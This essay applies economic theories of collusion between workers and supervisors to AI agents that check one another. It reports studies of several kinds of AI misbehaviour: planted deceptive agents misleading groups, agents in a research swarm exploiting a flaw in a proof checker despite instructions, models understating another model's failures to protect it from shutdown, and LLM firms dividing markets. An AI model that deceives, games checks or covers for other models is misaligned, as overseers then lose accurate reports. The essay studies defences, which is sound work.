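Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal publication 1986) describes an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, a supervisor observes something about the work and reports to the principal, and the principal pays them both. In his example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer tests a sample and reports how many failed. The owner sees only that the parts arrived.

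If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, the owner can easily solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, so that the engineer gains nothing by lying, and cutting the worker's pay for each reported fault.

Hidden payments ruin this solution because the worker can share the savings from a false report with the engineer. The two will submit whichever report earns them the most money in total. If they agree on this before the work starts, and the owner has no other evidence of quality, the engineer's reports are worthless and the owner should not hire an engineer.

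The result is less extreme if the owner eventually learns something about quality. If faulty parts later break in customers' hands, for instance, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to how many break, which gives the engineer a reason to put pressure on the worker.

Hidden deals often involve favours rather than money. Tirole mentions workers who avoid strikes and complaints when their foreman is friendly, defence contractors who hire the officials they used to deal with, and doctoral students who write papers for their advisers. Even if the owner notices the favour, proving it was part of a deal is hard, since a contractor can always claim to have hired the official for his talent. AI agents could trade approvals or good ratings in the same way.

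### The price of an honest report

A simple version of the theory assumes that a checker can hide evidence of a fault but can't invent it. If a bad report would cost the agent L, the agent will pay up to L to prevent it. Usually only part of that payment benefits the checker, because a favour may be worth less to the checker than it costs the agent, and the agent may break its promise. If k is the fraction that gets through, the checker will report honestly as long as

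reward for reporting a fault ≥ k × L

If L is 100 and k is 0.5, the owner has to offer a reward of 50. The owner pays it only when the checker reports a fault, so if that happens in one job out of ten, the average cost is 5 per job.

The formula leaves out anything else the checker gains from approving bad work. Suppose the operator also gives the reviewer 20 points for every completed change. A reviewer that reports a fault now gives up both the bribe and the 20 points, so the reward has to be at least 70. The operator could use a smaller reward if it stopped giving points for completed changes. A reviewer that shares the writer's goal is harder to deal with because it may approve the change without a bribe, and then lowering k won't help.

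If the checker can forge evidence, high rewards may lead it to invent faults, or to demand a bribe from an honest agent in return for not inventing one. Tirole raises a similar worry that supervisors who can fire workers could use that power for blackmail.

The owner could instead lower L, the agent's loss from a bad report. If L is only 20, the necessary reward drops to 10, but the agent has less reason to work carefully. Tirole argues that the threat of side deals helps explain why organisations often use weak incentives and rigid rules. A rule that rejects every change that fails a certain test leaves the reviewer with no decision to offer in a side deal, but it will sometimes reject a good change.

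Pairing rules aim to lower k. Courts usually won't enforce a side deal, so the two parties need another reason to trust each other, and a long relationship provides one. Tirole therefore sees an advantage in consultants and in civil servants who move between organisations. The same reasoning supports staff rotation. He adds that anonymous review at academic journals reduces the relationship between author and referee to a single encounter. An author who doesn't know the referee's identity can't offer a favour in advance or return one afterwards.

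The checker and the agent may also make their deal before the check. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) distinguish a deal to misreport what the supervisor found from a deal in which the supervisor stops looking. An owner who examines only the supervisor's evidence would miss the second kind, because the supervisor gathered none.

### What the colluders don't know about each other

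The condition above assumes that the agent knows how large a bribe the checker will accept. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed a theory of collusion in which the colluders have private information. To make a deal, they have to get each other to reveal it, and each has a reason to lie.

Suppose a bad report would cost the agent 100, and any bribe reaches the checker in full. Half of all checkers would accept 50. The other half are more afraid of being caught and would want 90. The agent can't tell which kind it faces and can make only one offer. An offer of 90 always works and saves the agent 10. An offer of 50 works half the time and saves 50 when it does, or 25 on average. The agent therefore offers 50, and half the deals fail, even though both sides could have gained from each one.

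Private information therefore gives the owner some protection. The owner might lose that protection if the checker and the agent are copies of the same model, since each could probably predict what the other would accept.

Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort show in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* that the cost of making a side deal depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervision is and how much the supervisor dislikes risk. This means k in the formula may change with L, so two agents that can't agree on a deal over a small job may still agree on one over a large job.

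### A cheap checker and an expensive one

Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) studied an owner who can use a cheap inside auditor, who may collude with the manager, and an expensive outside auditor, who doesn't collude. The owner can rely on the inside auditor for routine work and send in the outside auditor only some of the time, so the inside auditor can't be sure a false report will go unnoticed.

The formula above can be extended to show the effect. Suppose an outside checker re-examines a share q of the work that the inside checker has passed, and always finds the fault. The inside checker then pays a penalty F, and the agent loses L after all. A bribe is now worth only (1 − q) × L to the agent, because it may not work. The inside checker will stay honest if

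reward + q × F ≥ k × (1 − q) × L

With L at 100, k at 0.5 and q at 20%, the right side falls from 50 to 40. If the penalty is 50, the expected penalty is 10, so the owner can reduce the reward from 50 to 30. If the penalty is 200, the expected penalty is 40, so no reward is necessary.

Whether this saves money depends on what the outside checks cost. The owner pays the reward only when the inside checker reports a fault, but pays for outside checks on a fifth of all the work that passes. With a larger penalty, the owner could order fewer outside checks, but only if the inside checker has that much to lose. If the checker is a short-lived agent, its operator would have to bear the penalty, as with a bad record.

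The theory also assumes that the outside checker is honest. If it can be bribed too, the owner needs someone to check it. Tirole makes this point about special police units that investigate the police.

### Drawing the checkers at random

Random assignment makes it harder to arrange a deal in advance. If an owner picks one reviewer at random from a pool of 100, an agent that has bribed one of them has a 1% chance of getting that reviewer.

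But an agent may have several allies in the pool. With 10 allies among 100 reviewers, a single random reviewer is an ally 10% of the time. If the owner draws two different reviewers, the chance that both are allies is 10/100 × 9/99, or about 0.9%. If the owner draws three and follows the majority, the agent needs at least two allies among them, which happens about 2.6% of the time.

| Allies among 100 reviewers | One reviewer is an ally | Both of two are allies | At least two of three are allies | At least one of three is an ally |
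|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 27% |
| 30 | 30% | 8.8% | 21% | 66% |
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 88% |

As the last column shows, adding reviewers helps the dishonest agent if one approval out of three is enough. A panel of two that must agree protects best against bad approvals, but it lets a single hostile reviewer block good work.

Majority voting stops helping once half the pool are allies of the agent being checked, and above that point a panel of three is worse than a single reviewer. A pool of copies of one model could easily pass that point, because whatever persuades one copy to go along may persuade them all. The pool therefore still needs screening, even when reviewers are assigned at random.

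An agent must also not be able to keep resubmitting a rejected change to new panels. Otherwise, a 2.6% chance per attempt grows to about 41% over 20 attempts. The owner can prevent this by sending resubmissions to the same panel or limiting how many are allowed.

### Random reviewers who know the subject

A reviewer chosen purely at random may know nothing about the work. Academic conferences face this problem when they assign many papers to reviewers at once. They usually give each pair of reviewer and paper a similarity score, based on the reviewer's past work and on "bids" that state which papers the reviewer would like to review. Software then finds the assignment with the highest total score.

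Dishonest reviewers can choose their papers by manipulating their bids. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a report that a group of committee members and authors at a computing conference had colluded to bid for one another's papers and push for their acceptance. Other reviewers bid for papers they dislike so they can reject them.

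Their solution is to limit how likely any reviewer is to get any particular paper. The conference sets a cap Q for each pair of reviewer and paper, which can be lower if the reviewer and author have worked together before. An algorithm then chooses a probability F for each pair:

maximise the sum of (similarity × F) over all pairs, with F ≤ Q for every pair

Each paper's probabilities must add up to the number of reviewers it needs, and each reviewer's must add up to no more than that reviewer's workload. A second algorithm then draws an assignment that respects these limits, so that each pair occurs with its chosen probability. With two papers, two reviewers and a 50% probability for every pair, this amounts to flipping a coin to decide who gets which paper.

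Suppose a paper needs one reviewer, and the two best candidates have scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Without a cap, the first candidate always gets the paper. With a 50% cap, each gets it half the time, and the average score is 0.8, or 89% of the best possible. A dishonest reviewer who fakes a perfect score gets the paper at most half the time.

On data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, capping each reviewer's chance of being assigned a given paper at 50% kept 90.8% of the highest possible total similarity between reviewers and papers. That is a small loss in match quality, but a 50% cap is also weak protection. To make a dishonest reviewer succeed less often, a conference has to lower the cap and accept worse matches. If each paper needs three reviewers from a pool of 100, the cap can't go below 3%, where assignment is completely random.

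Capping each reviewer's chance of being assigned to a paper doesn't stop two colluders from reviewing it together, because the draw could still pick both of them half the time. With three reviewers per paper, those two could outvote the honest one. Jecmen and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits on pairs of reviewers is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. But there is a fast method if the conference sorts reviewers into separate groups, such as by university, and allows at most one from each group per paper. In the tests, this restriction did not reduce the similarity the algorithm achieved.

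An operator could group AI agents by owner or by underlying model. This works only if the operator knows which agents belong together, so it would not separate colluders with no visible connection.

Random assignment also helps after the review. If a conference published its scores and a predictable assignment method, authors could work out who had reviewed their papers and return the favour. With random assignment, they can work out only how likely each reviewer was to have been assigned to their papers.

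Conferences have since used the method. Saveski, Jecmen and co-authors (2023) analysed reviews from two venues that had randomised their assignments, including the large AI conference AAAI in 2022, and found that randomisation lowered review quality only slightly. Their result does not show how much collusion randomisation prevented, which is much harder to measure because successful colluders don't report themselves.

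### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best field evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years.

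About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, compared with an average of about 24,000 under the old system.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
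- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The old system was as bad as Tirole's model would suggest. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but the repeated readings showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of factories were just below the limit, compared with only 19% in the repeated readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The usual price of an audit was below the estimated cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably did not take them.

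The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of this reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few control factories with very high readings. Limiting the influence of extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

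Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution and less compliance at factories in the new system. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement. Relying on vetting alone is risky, because an auditor who passes a test under one system may still lie under another.

The old system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. But factories could still choose their next auditor, so an auditor known for leniency would keep finding work.

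Because all the treated factories got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much random assignment contributed alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without random assignment, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, and side payments are easier to arrange. Without back-checks, the auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. Random assignment is also not enough if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

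There is some evidence on the separate effects of accuracy pay and checks, though not from randomisation. The pollution levels that auditors reported at treated factories fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, apparently because they realised that checks could happen there too.

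*Bribery* (Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen, 2016) supports separating the checker's income from the verdict. In its experiment, two people competed for a prize, and both could bribe the referee who chose the winner. The bribes distorted the decision when the referee could keep only the winner's bribe, but had no influence when the referee could keep both regardless of the decision. The referees seem to have acted out of greed rather than a wish to return a favour, so for them the problem was income that depended on the verdict.

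### When two people behave worse than one

Many organisations require a second person to approve important decisions, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested this rule in a standard corruption game and found that it increased corruption. By the arithmetic above, it should have made corruption harder, because a firm has to win over two officials instead of one.

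The result contradicted the prediction of a simple economic model, and messages between the decision-makers help to explain why. In their discussions, they gave more weight to maximising their own profit than to arguments for protecting others. Two officials could talk each other into taking a bribe that one deciding alone might have felt uneasy about.

The effect of adding a second person may depend on who has to agree. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, added a second person to the side paying the bribe. This made no difference when the game was played once but reduced bribes when it was repeated. A second person therefore doesn't always increase corruption, but there are too few experiments to justify a general rule.

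Weisel and Shalvi (2015) found a similar problem without bribes, in the dice experiment that the Amsterdam study of partner choice was modeled on. Pairs again earned money only when their reports matched, but they rolled their dice in private, so only the overall pattern of reports could reveal lying. Each pair played 20 rounds and received payment for one chosen at random.

Pairs who reported their dice rolls honestly would match three or four times in 20 rounds. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* recounts that pairs' reports were much further from honest rolls than those of people who played for themselves, though a later replication found a smaller effect. *Collaborative Dishonesty* found that children in pairs who shared in each other's winnings also cheated more than children who played only for themselves.

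Researchers disagree about why people collude. *Why people engage in corrupt collaboration* discusses the idea that honesty conflicts with the wish to return a favour, so people lie out of loyalty to their partner. But *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that an oath to be honest reduced lying, while a commitment to another person made no difference. If loyalty were the main cause, a stronger commitment to the partner should have increased lying.

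The more important difference for design between the dice game and the Gujarat audits is how people were paid. In the dice game, the second player earned nothing unless the two reports matched, so honesty usually cost both players money. Auditors in Gujarat's new system earned the same fee in the first year whatever the readings showed, and earned more for accuracy in the second year. The officials in Schikora's study also discussed their decision with each other, while reviewers drawn at random can each give a verdict without talking to the others.

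An owner who adds a second reviewer to the software project should therefore choose it at random, collect its verdict before it can talk to the first reviewer, and reward it equally for approvals and rejections. Equal rewards don't rule out a bribe, so the owner also needs someone else to re-examine a random share of the approved changes.

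## Do AI agents catch each other's deception when one is set to check another?

A checker that gains nothing from a false report can still let deception through. It may lack the power to stop a harmful decision, or it may believe what the other agent tells it. A designer can solve the first problem in advance by carefully choosing which decisions each agent controls. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents notice lies and what they do about them.

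### Giving several agents the power to prevent harm

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, study processes in which agents take turns making decisions and some outcomes are harmful. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point before it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the other agents did. A process has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for each harmful outcome it can reach.

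The main example has six factories and three lakes, A, B and C. The factories take turns, and each must dump one load of pollutant. Factories 1 and 4 can use lake A or B, factories 2 and 5 can use B or C, and factories 3 and 6 can use A or C. Four factories can therefore reach each lake, and the fish in a lake die only if all four use it.

If a single AI agent decides for all six factories, it can easily avoid harm, but nobody can correct its mistakes. Suppose instead that three agents share the work. One controls factories 1 and 4, another controls 2 and 5, and another controls 3 and 6. After the first three loads, there are two possibilities:

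- Each lake has one load. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake, so no lake can get more than three loads and the fish are safe.
- One lake has two loads. Its fish die only if both of the remaining factories that can reach it use it. Different agents control those two factories, so either agent could have prevented the harm by using another lake.

This arrangement has two-oversight, but two agents would be enough to achieve it. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of the decisions gives k-oversight, then a division among k agents does too. Here, one agent can control the first three factories and another the last three. Either agent can ensure that no lake gets more than three loads, whatever the other does, by spreading its own loads evenly over the lakes.

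The proof numbers each point in the process by the smallest number of avoidable bad choices that could lead from there to harm. Points where harm is inevitable get 0. A single choice can lower the number by at most one, and at every point at least one choice doesn't lower it. Agent 1 makes the decisions at all points numbered 1, agent 2 at all points numbered 2, and so on up to k. If the process starts at k or higher, it can reach harm only by passing through every number from k down to 0, so each of the k agents must have made an avoidable bad choice.

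The number at the starting point is also the highest k the process allows, and a computer can work it out in polynomial time. It depends on the process rather than on how many agents take part. In a smaller example with three factories, where two loads are enough to kill the fish in a lake, no division of the decisions gives two-oversight. A designer who wants more oversight there has to change the process, for instance by adding a step where someone can stop it.

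The same reasoning applies to the software project. If a change needs one reviewer's approval, the writer could have left out the hole and the reviewer could have rejected the change, so there is two-oversight. If two reviewers must both approve, there is three-oversight. But suppose three reviewers vote in turn and two approvals are enough. If the first two approve a faulty change, neither could have been sure of blocking it, because the other two reviewers might have outvoted the objection. Only the writer is responsible, so this panel provides less oversight than a single reviewer.

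Mohsen and Naumov claim, without proving it as a theorem, that (k+1)-oversight defends against k colluding agents. If k+1 agents can each prevent a harm and only k of them are colluding, at least one honest agent can prevent it. The harm therefore never happens if honest agents always prevent harm when they can. A writer and a reviewer with a side deal are two colluders, so the owner needs three-oversight, which a second reviewer with a veto would provide.

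The weak point is the assumption that honest agents always prevent harm when they can. In the model, agents know what has happened so far and which endings are harmful. A real reviewer that believes the writer's description can reject a faulty change but sees no reason to. Two reviewers with the same blind spots may both miss the flaw, and a reviewer that finds it may still approve the change if the reward for reporting it is too small. The theorem would still hold for a group of agents that never prevented anything.

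### How much damage one liar can do

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested what happens when one model lies in a group that trusts all its members. In each group, three models each answered a question, three more read those answers and wrote their own, and a seventh, the aggregator, used the second set to write the final answer.

In one test, an automatic judge compared an aggregator model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older GPT-4 model. Adjusted for answer length, the aggregator's win rate was 38.1% when it worked alone and 49.2% when six honest agents helped it. The researchers then told one of the six to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence. The win rate fell to 37.9%, so a single deceptive agent eliminated the gain from the group's help.

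The damage was greater on a multiple-choice reading test with four options per question. The aggregator could not see the text, and each of the other agents saw only part of it. Accuracy fell from 92.8% with honest agents to 44.3% when one agent in the second set argued for a wrong answer and against the right one. The aggregator scored 37.9% with no help.

It would have done better to ignore the liar. In several versions of the reading test, removing the liar's answer raised accuracy by 15 to 45 percentage points, even though this also meant losing that agent's part of the text.

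A more capable aggregator only sometimes defended well against a liar. On an easier version of the reading test, where the other agents all saw the full text, one liar cut accuracy from 98% to 72% with a small aggregator, but only from 99% to 92% with a very large one. On the 805 questions, the liar did about the same damage regardless of the aggregator's size.

### Defences modelled on a Venetian election

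The Republic of Venice elected its leader, the doge, through alternating rounds of voting and random selection, so that no family could control the result. Wolf and colleagues borrowed this idea for some of their defences, none of which requires anyone to know who is lying:

- **Random selections and a vote:** The aggregator answers the question several times, each time using a different selection of the second set's three answers. The most common result wins.
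- **Random selections and sorting:** The aggregator again answers several times. Software sorts the results into two groups by meaning and discards the smaller group, and the aggregator writes a final answer from the rest.
- **Filtering:** Software sorts the second set's three answers directly and discards the minority before the aggregator sees them.
- **Labelling:** The aggregator sees all three answers, along with the group that each belongs to.

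| Condition | Reading accuracy | Win rate on the 805 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No liar | 92% | 49.2% |
| One liar, no defence | 44% | 37.9% |
| Random selections and a vote | 61% | Not applicable |
| Random selections and sorting | 80% | 50.1% |
| Filtering | 82% | 50.2% |
| Labelling | 55% | Not applicable |

The two best defences recovered at least three-quarters of the lost reading accuracy and all of the lost win rate. The simple vote was less effective, perhaps because four of the seven possible selections from three answers include the liar's. Labelling was worse still, so telling the aggregator which answers disagreed evidently helped little.

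These methods treat the agent that disagrees with the others as the liar, which is risky if more than one agent is lying. Wolf and colleagues tested them against only one liar. If two of the three agents in the second set told the same lie, filtering would probably discard the honest answer. It could also discard an honest agent that knows something the others don't, like the agent with the decisive fact in Anthropic's job-candidate experiment.

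### Should the group or an outsider look for the liar?

*Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared these two options using five copies of a small Qwen model, each trained for a different field, and a malicious sixth. In some groups, the models exchanged answers or feedback. In others, called routed groups, software sent each question to a single model.

The damage depended on how the researchers made the sixth model malicious. In routed groups, a model with harmful instructions lowered performance by about 3% on average, while a model trained with reversed rewards lowered it by about 12%. Experiments that simply tell a model to lie may therefore understate the danger.

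In one defence, the members of a group voted on which models looked suspicious and excluded them before starting work. In another, an outside supervisor scored each model's first answer and disabled the lowest-scoring models. Defences with a supervisor restored performance to 96.8% of its original level on average, about 4.5 percentage points more than those without one. The average across all the defences was 95.3%.

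The supervisors' lead is weak evidence that outsiders are better than peers at spotting a liar, because it came entirely from the routed groups. In those groups, the defence without a supervisor involved no checking by peers; the software sent some questions to its second choice of model. In groups whose members did vote on one another, the published scores average 0.52 with the vote and 0.53 or 0.52 with a supervisor, depending on the supervisor's type.

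These groups had averaged only 0.48 before the malicious model joined, so some of the recovery under both defences probably came from removing honest models' weak answers rather than from catching the malicious model.

The defences were less successful on a safety test, where performance returned to about 89% of its original level on average and 75% in the worst case. They were tested against only one malicious model at a time. Without a defence, five malicious models lowered the safety score by 88%. As with panels of reviewers, a vote among the group's members stops helping once half of them are malicious. An outside supervisor doesn't need an honest majority, but the whole group then depends on the supervisor.

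*Who's the Mole?* (2025) points to the same trade-off. Agents that hid their malicious intentions did the most damage on open-ended tasks when the group had no central coordinator. A coordinator may limit the damage, unless it is the malicious agent.

### Stepping in before an agent acts

Voting and supervision happen after agents have answered. Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tried to prevent mistakes instead. In their main game, one agent has a description of a culprit and another can see ten suspects. The two agents exchange information until the first accuses someone, which ends the game.

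A monitor measures how certain each agent is about its next choice. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and probabilities spread over many options indicate uncertainty. A classifier trained on earlier games uses these measurements and the number of turns so far to estimate the group's chance of success. If the chance is too low, the monitor restarts the conversation.

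With one Qwen model, the agents found the culprit in 60% of games without the monitor, 70% with one restart allowed and 72% with two. The success rate was only 57% when just the uncertain agent had to redo its step, probably because the false information was still in the conversation. The largest gain across all versions of the game was 17.4 percentage points, and games took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many turns on average.

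In a second game, agents shared a stock of fish. With the monitor, 55% of groups kept the stock alive, compared with 35% without it, but each figure has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gain is very uncertain.

"Rogue" is a misleading word for what this monitor detects. Barbi and colleagues examined 50 alarms. In 48% of them, an agent had shared false information by mistake. In another 28%, an agent was repeating questions, had lost track of its role or had forgotten something important, and the remaining 24% showed no clear fault. These results are good evidence that the monitor catches confusion, but not that it catches deception, because an agent that lies on purpose need not be uncertain.

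### Detecting liars that support each other

Two deceptive agents can make each other more believable. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two malicious agents try to persuade a group to remove a necessary safety check from a program. An honest agent refutes them with facts when they argue separately, but they convince it when they endorse each other's claims.

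Tao and colleagues tested this in groups of five agents, two of them malicious. Coordinated attackers misled the group in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the tactic, while attackers acting individually did so in 27% to 47%. These figures are averages over five sets of questions.

Their defence, GroupGuard, has three stages. First, an auditor agent records who supports whom and who questions whom, looking for agents that mostly endorse one another while attacking outsiders, or that all attack the same target. Honest agents who are right will also support one another, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of collusion. Second, GroupGuard gives the suspects test questions that malicious and honest agents tend to answer differently. Third, if an agent fails, the system blocks its outgoing messages and leaves the rest of the network intact.

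The second stage works as a screening test for agents already inside the system, which is useful because an agent may behave well at admission and start colluding later. Tao and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 88% in their best result, not on average. They chose the test questions in simulations where they knew which agents were malicious. The questions might work less well on agents like Cahyono's, which had no instructions to mislead anyone.

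### When a hundred agents found a way to cheat

In all of these experiments on deception, researchers planted the liars. In Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), agents cheated without being told to. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, and software checked each proof. The agents were told not to bypass the check and that any attempt to do so would earn no credit. They could post on a public message board, send private messages and see every accepted proof in a shared library.

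In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the checking software. Others learned the trick from the library and later from messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

| Group | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the exploit despite the instructions | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
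| Refused and raised the alarm | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 24 (63%) objected. They warned others in private and on the public board, demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats, and suggested repairs to the software. One stopped working on proofs in protest.

None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody read the agents' reports to the organisers during the run, and the whistleblowers had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it. They noticed the deception and were willing to act, but lacked the power that peer k-oversight is meant to guarantee.

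If every agent had that power, an agent could block a rival's honest proof, and someone would have to settle the dispute. The DeepMind researchers recommend graduated sanctions and a procedure for resolving conflicts, but the whistleblowers had neither, so the study doesn't show how well either would work.

The reward system probably encouraged both cheating and whistleblowing. Once one agent's proof was accepted, no other agent could get credit for that problem, so honest agents lost work to the cheats. Some gave up and joined them, partly because they had seen others cheat without any penalty. But the same losses gave honest agents a reason to complain. A reviewer that earns credit for approving bad code has no such reason, so the 63% figure may be a poor guide to how often it would speak up.

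The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. It also argues that cutting off communication would not have prevented the cheating and would have stopped the agents from auditing one another. The claim about auditing is stronger than the claim about prevention. The agent that discovered the flaw needed no help, but many of the others learned about it from the library, so removing the library would probably have slowed the spread.

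A designer might keep the benefits of an open library by holding back each new proof until a randomly chosen agent has examined it. The examiner would need the authority to reject the proof and a reward that doesn't depend on its verdict. This review would delay honest work too, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the checking software fails.

### Checkers that protect other models

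A checker may also recognise a failure and deliberately understate it. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on a study of seven leading models by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. The results suggest that an AI supervisor may not assess another agent accurately if it thinks a bad review could get that agent shut down.

Like a reviewer that shares the writer's goal, such a checker can protect another agent without being offered anything in return. It also needs no contact with that agent, so rotating partners and blocking messages would do little to stop it. Random assignment would also do little if many models share the tendency.

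One proposed remedy is to hide from the checker which model did the work. The operator would remove names and other labels, and keep a private record of which model did what. None of the experiments described here compared checkers that knew the model's identity with checkers that didn't.

Hiding the model's name might also not address the cause. The finding that Fortune describes depends on the supervisor's belief about the consequences of its review, and a supervisor could protect an agent even if it isn't told which model the agent runs on. An operator could instead ask the checker only whether a particular piece of work is correct, and let a separate process decide the agent's future. A useful experiment would give every checker the same faulty work and separately vary whether it is told the model's identity and whether it is told the consequences of a bad review.

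## How do vetting and pairing compare with changing rules, incentives or training?

When one operator owns both the writer and the reviewer in the software project, finding a better reviewer is an indirect way to stop them colluding. They collude because the operator rewards completed changes. The operator could end that reward, fine the agents for false approvals, or train the reviewer not to give them. Vetting and pairing are worthwhile only if they achieve something these measures can't, or achieve the same result with fewer resources.

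### A ban with and without penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a written ban and an enforced rule in markets where two firms set their output rather than their prices. Each firm can make two products, and each product's price falls as total output rises. The firms can't exchange messages, but they can collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other.

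The study builds on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can earn more by dividing the market between them. One firm makes product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the other has the reverse costs. Each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. If each firm chooses its best output given the other's, both products sell for about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

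Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms had instructions only to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also prohibited coordination, market division and restricting output, and mentioned that their decisions might be monitored, but named no penalty. In the third, a program checked the public output figures for signs of collusion. It first issued warnings, then took 35% to 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could suspend repeat offenders. Each round, the firms received a notice of their current status and how to return to good standing.

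The researchers graded each run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). They based the grade on how much more the firms specialised than under competition, and how much more each product's market was concentrated in one firm.

| Models running the two firms | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
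| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Grok and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Average | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share of runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The choice of models mattered much less than enforcement. Without a rule, collusion averaged 3.22 in mixed pairs and 2.98 in pairs of the same model, so mixing providers did not reduce it. Even the least collusive combination without a rule scored higher (2.80) than the most collusive one under the enforced rule (2.07).

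The written ban failed because dividing the market remained just as profitable. The paper gives a condition for deterring a firm that cares only about profit:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

In the example, colluding earns a firm an extra 356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 comes to 630, so it deters the firm only if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. With no penalty, the expected fine is zero, and the ban works only if the model obeys it for its own sake. Grok partly did, while GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it, though with only 15 runs per cell the increase may be due to chance. In a pricing game, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini agents did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion. A ban is easy to add, but an operator can't assume that it will work in a new setting.

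The figures for the enforced rule probably overstate how well it worked. The fines targeted specialisation and concentration, which the grades also measure, and the notices told firms to diversify. The lower grades therefore show that the agents responded to the rule, but not that customers paid less. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves account for part of that drop. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice in the notices. The threat alone was rarely enough, since 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one warning or fine.

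### Deposits that reward betrayal

Rotation makes betrayal more tempting by shortening the relationship between colluders. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose directly paying colluders to betray each other. Their system is for agents that control robots and divide up tasks, but the payment scheme doesn't depend on robots.

Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that has agreed to collude can then report the plan to the system's manager, who watches whether the accused agents carry it out. If they do, they lose their deposits and the informer collects them. An agent that makes a false report loses a second deposit, which it has to pay when reporting. Reports made after the damage has begun earn nothing, so an agent can't profit from the collusion first and inform later. Informing pays if

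(number of colluders − 1) × deposit ≥ what one colluder would earn

If each colluder would earn 3,000, deposits of 3,000 can break up a pair, and deposits of 1,000 can break up a group of four. Deposits also work for short-lived agents, because the operator puts up the money in advance.

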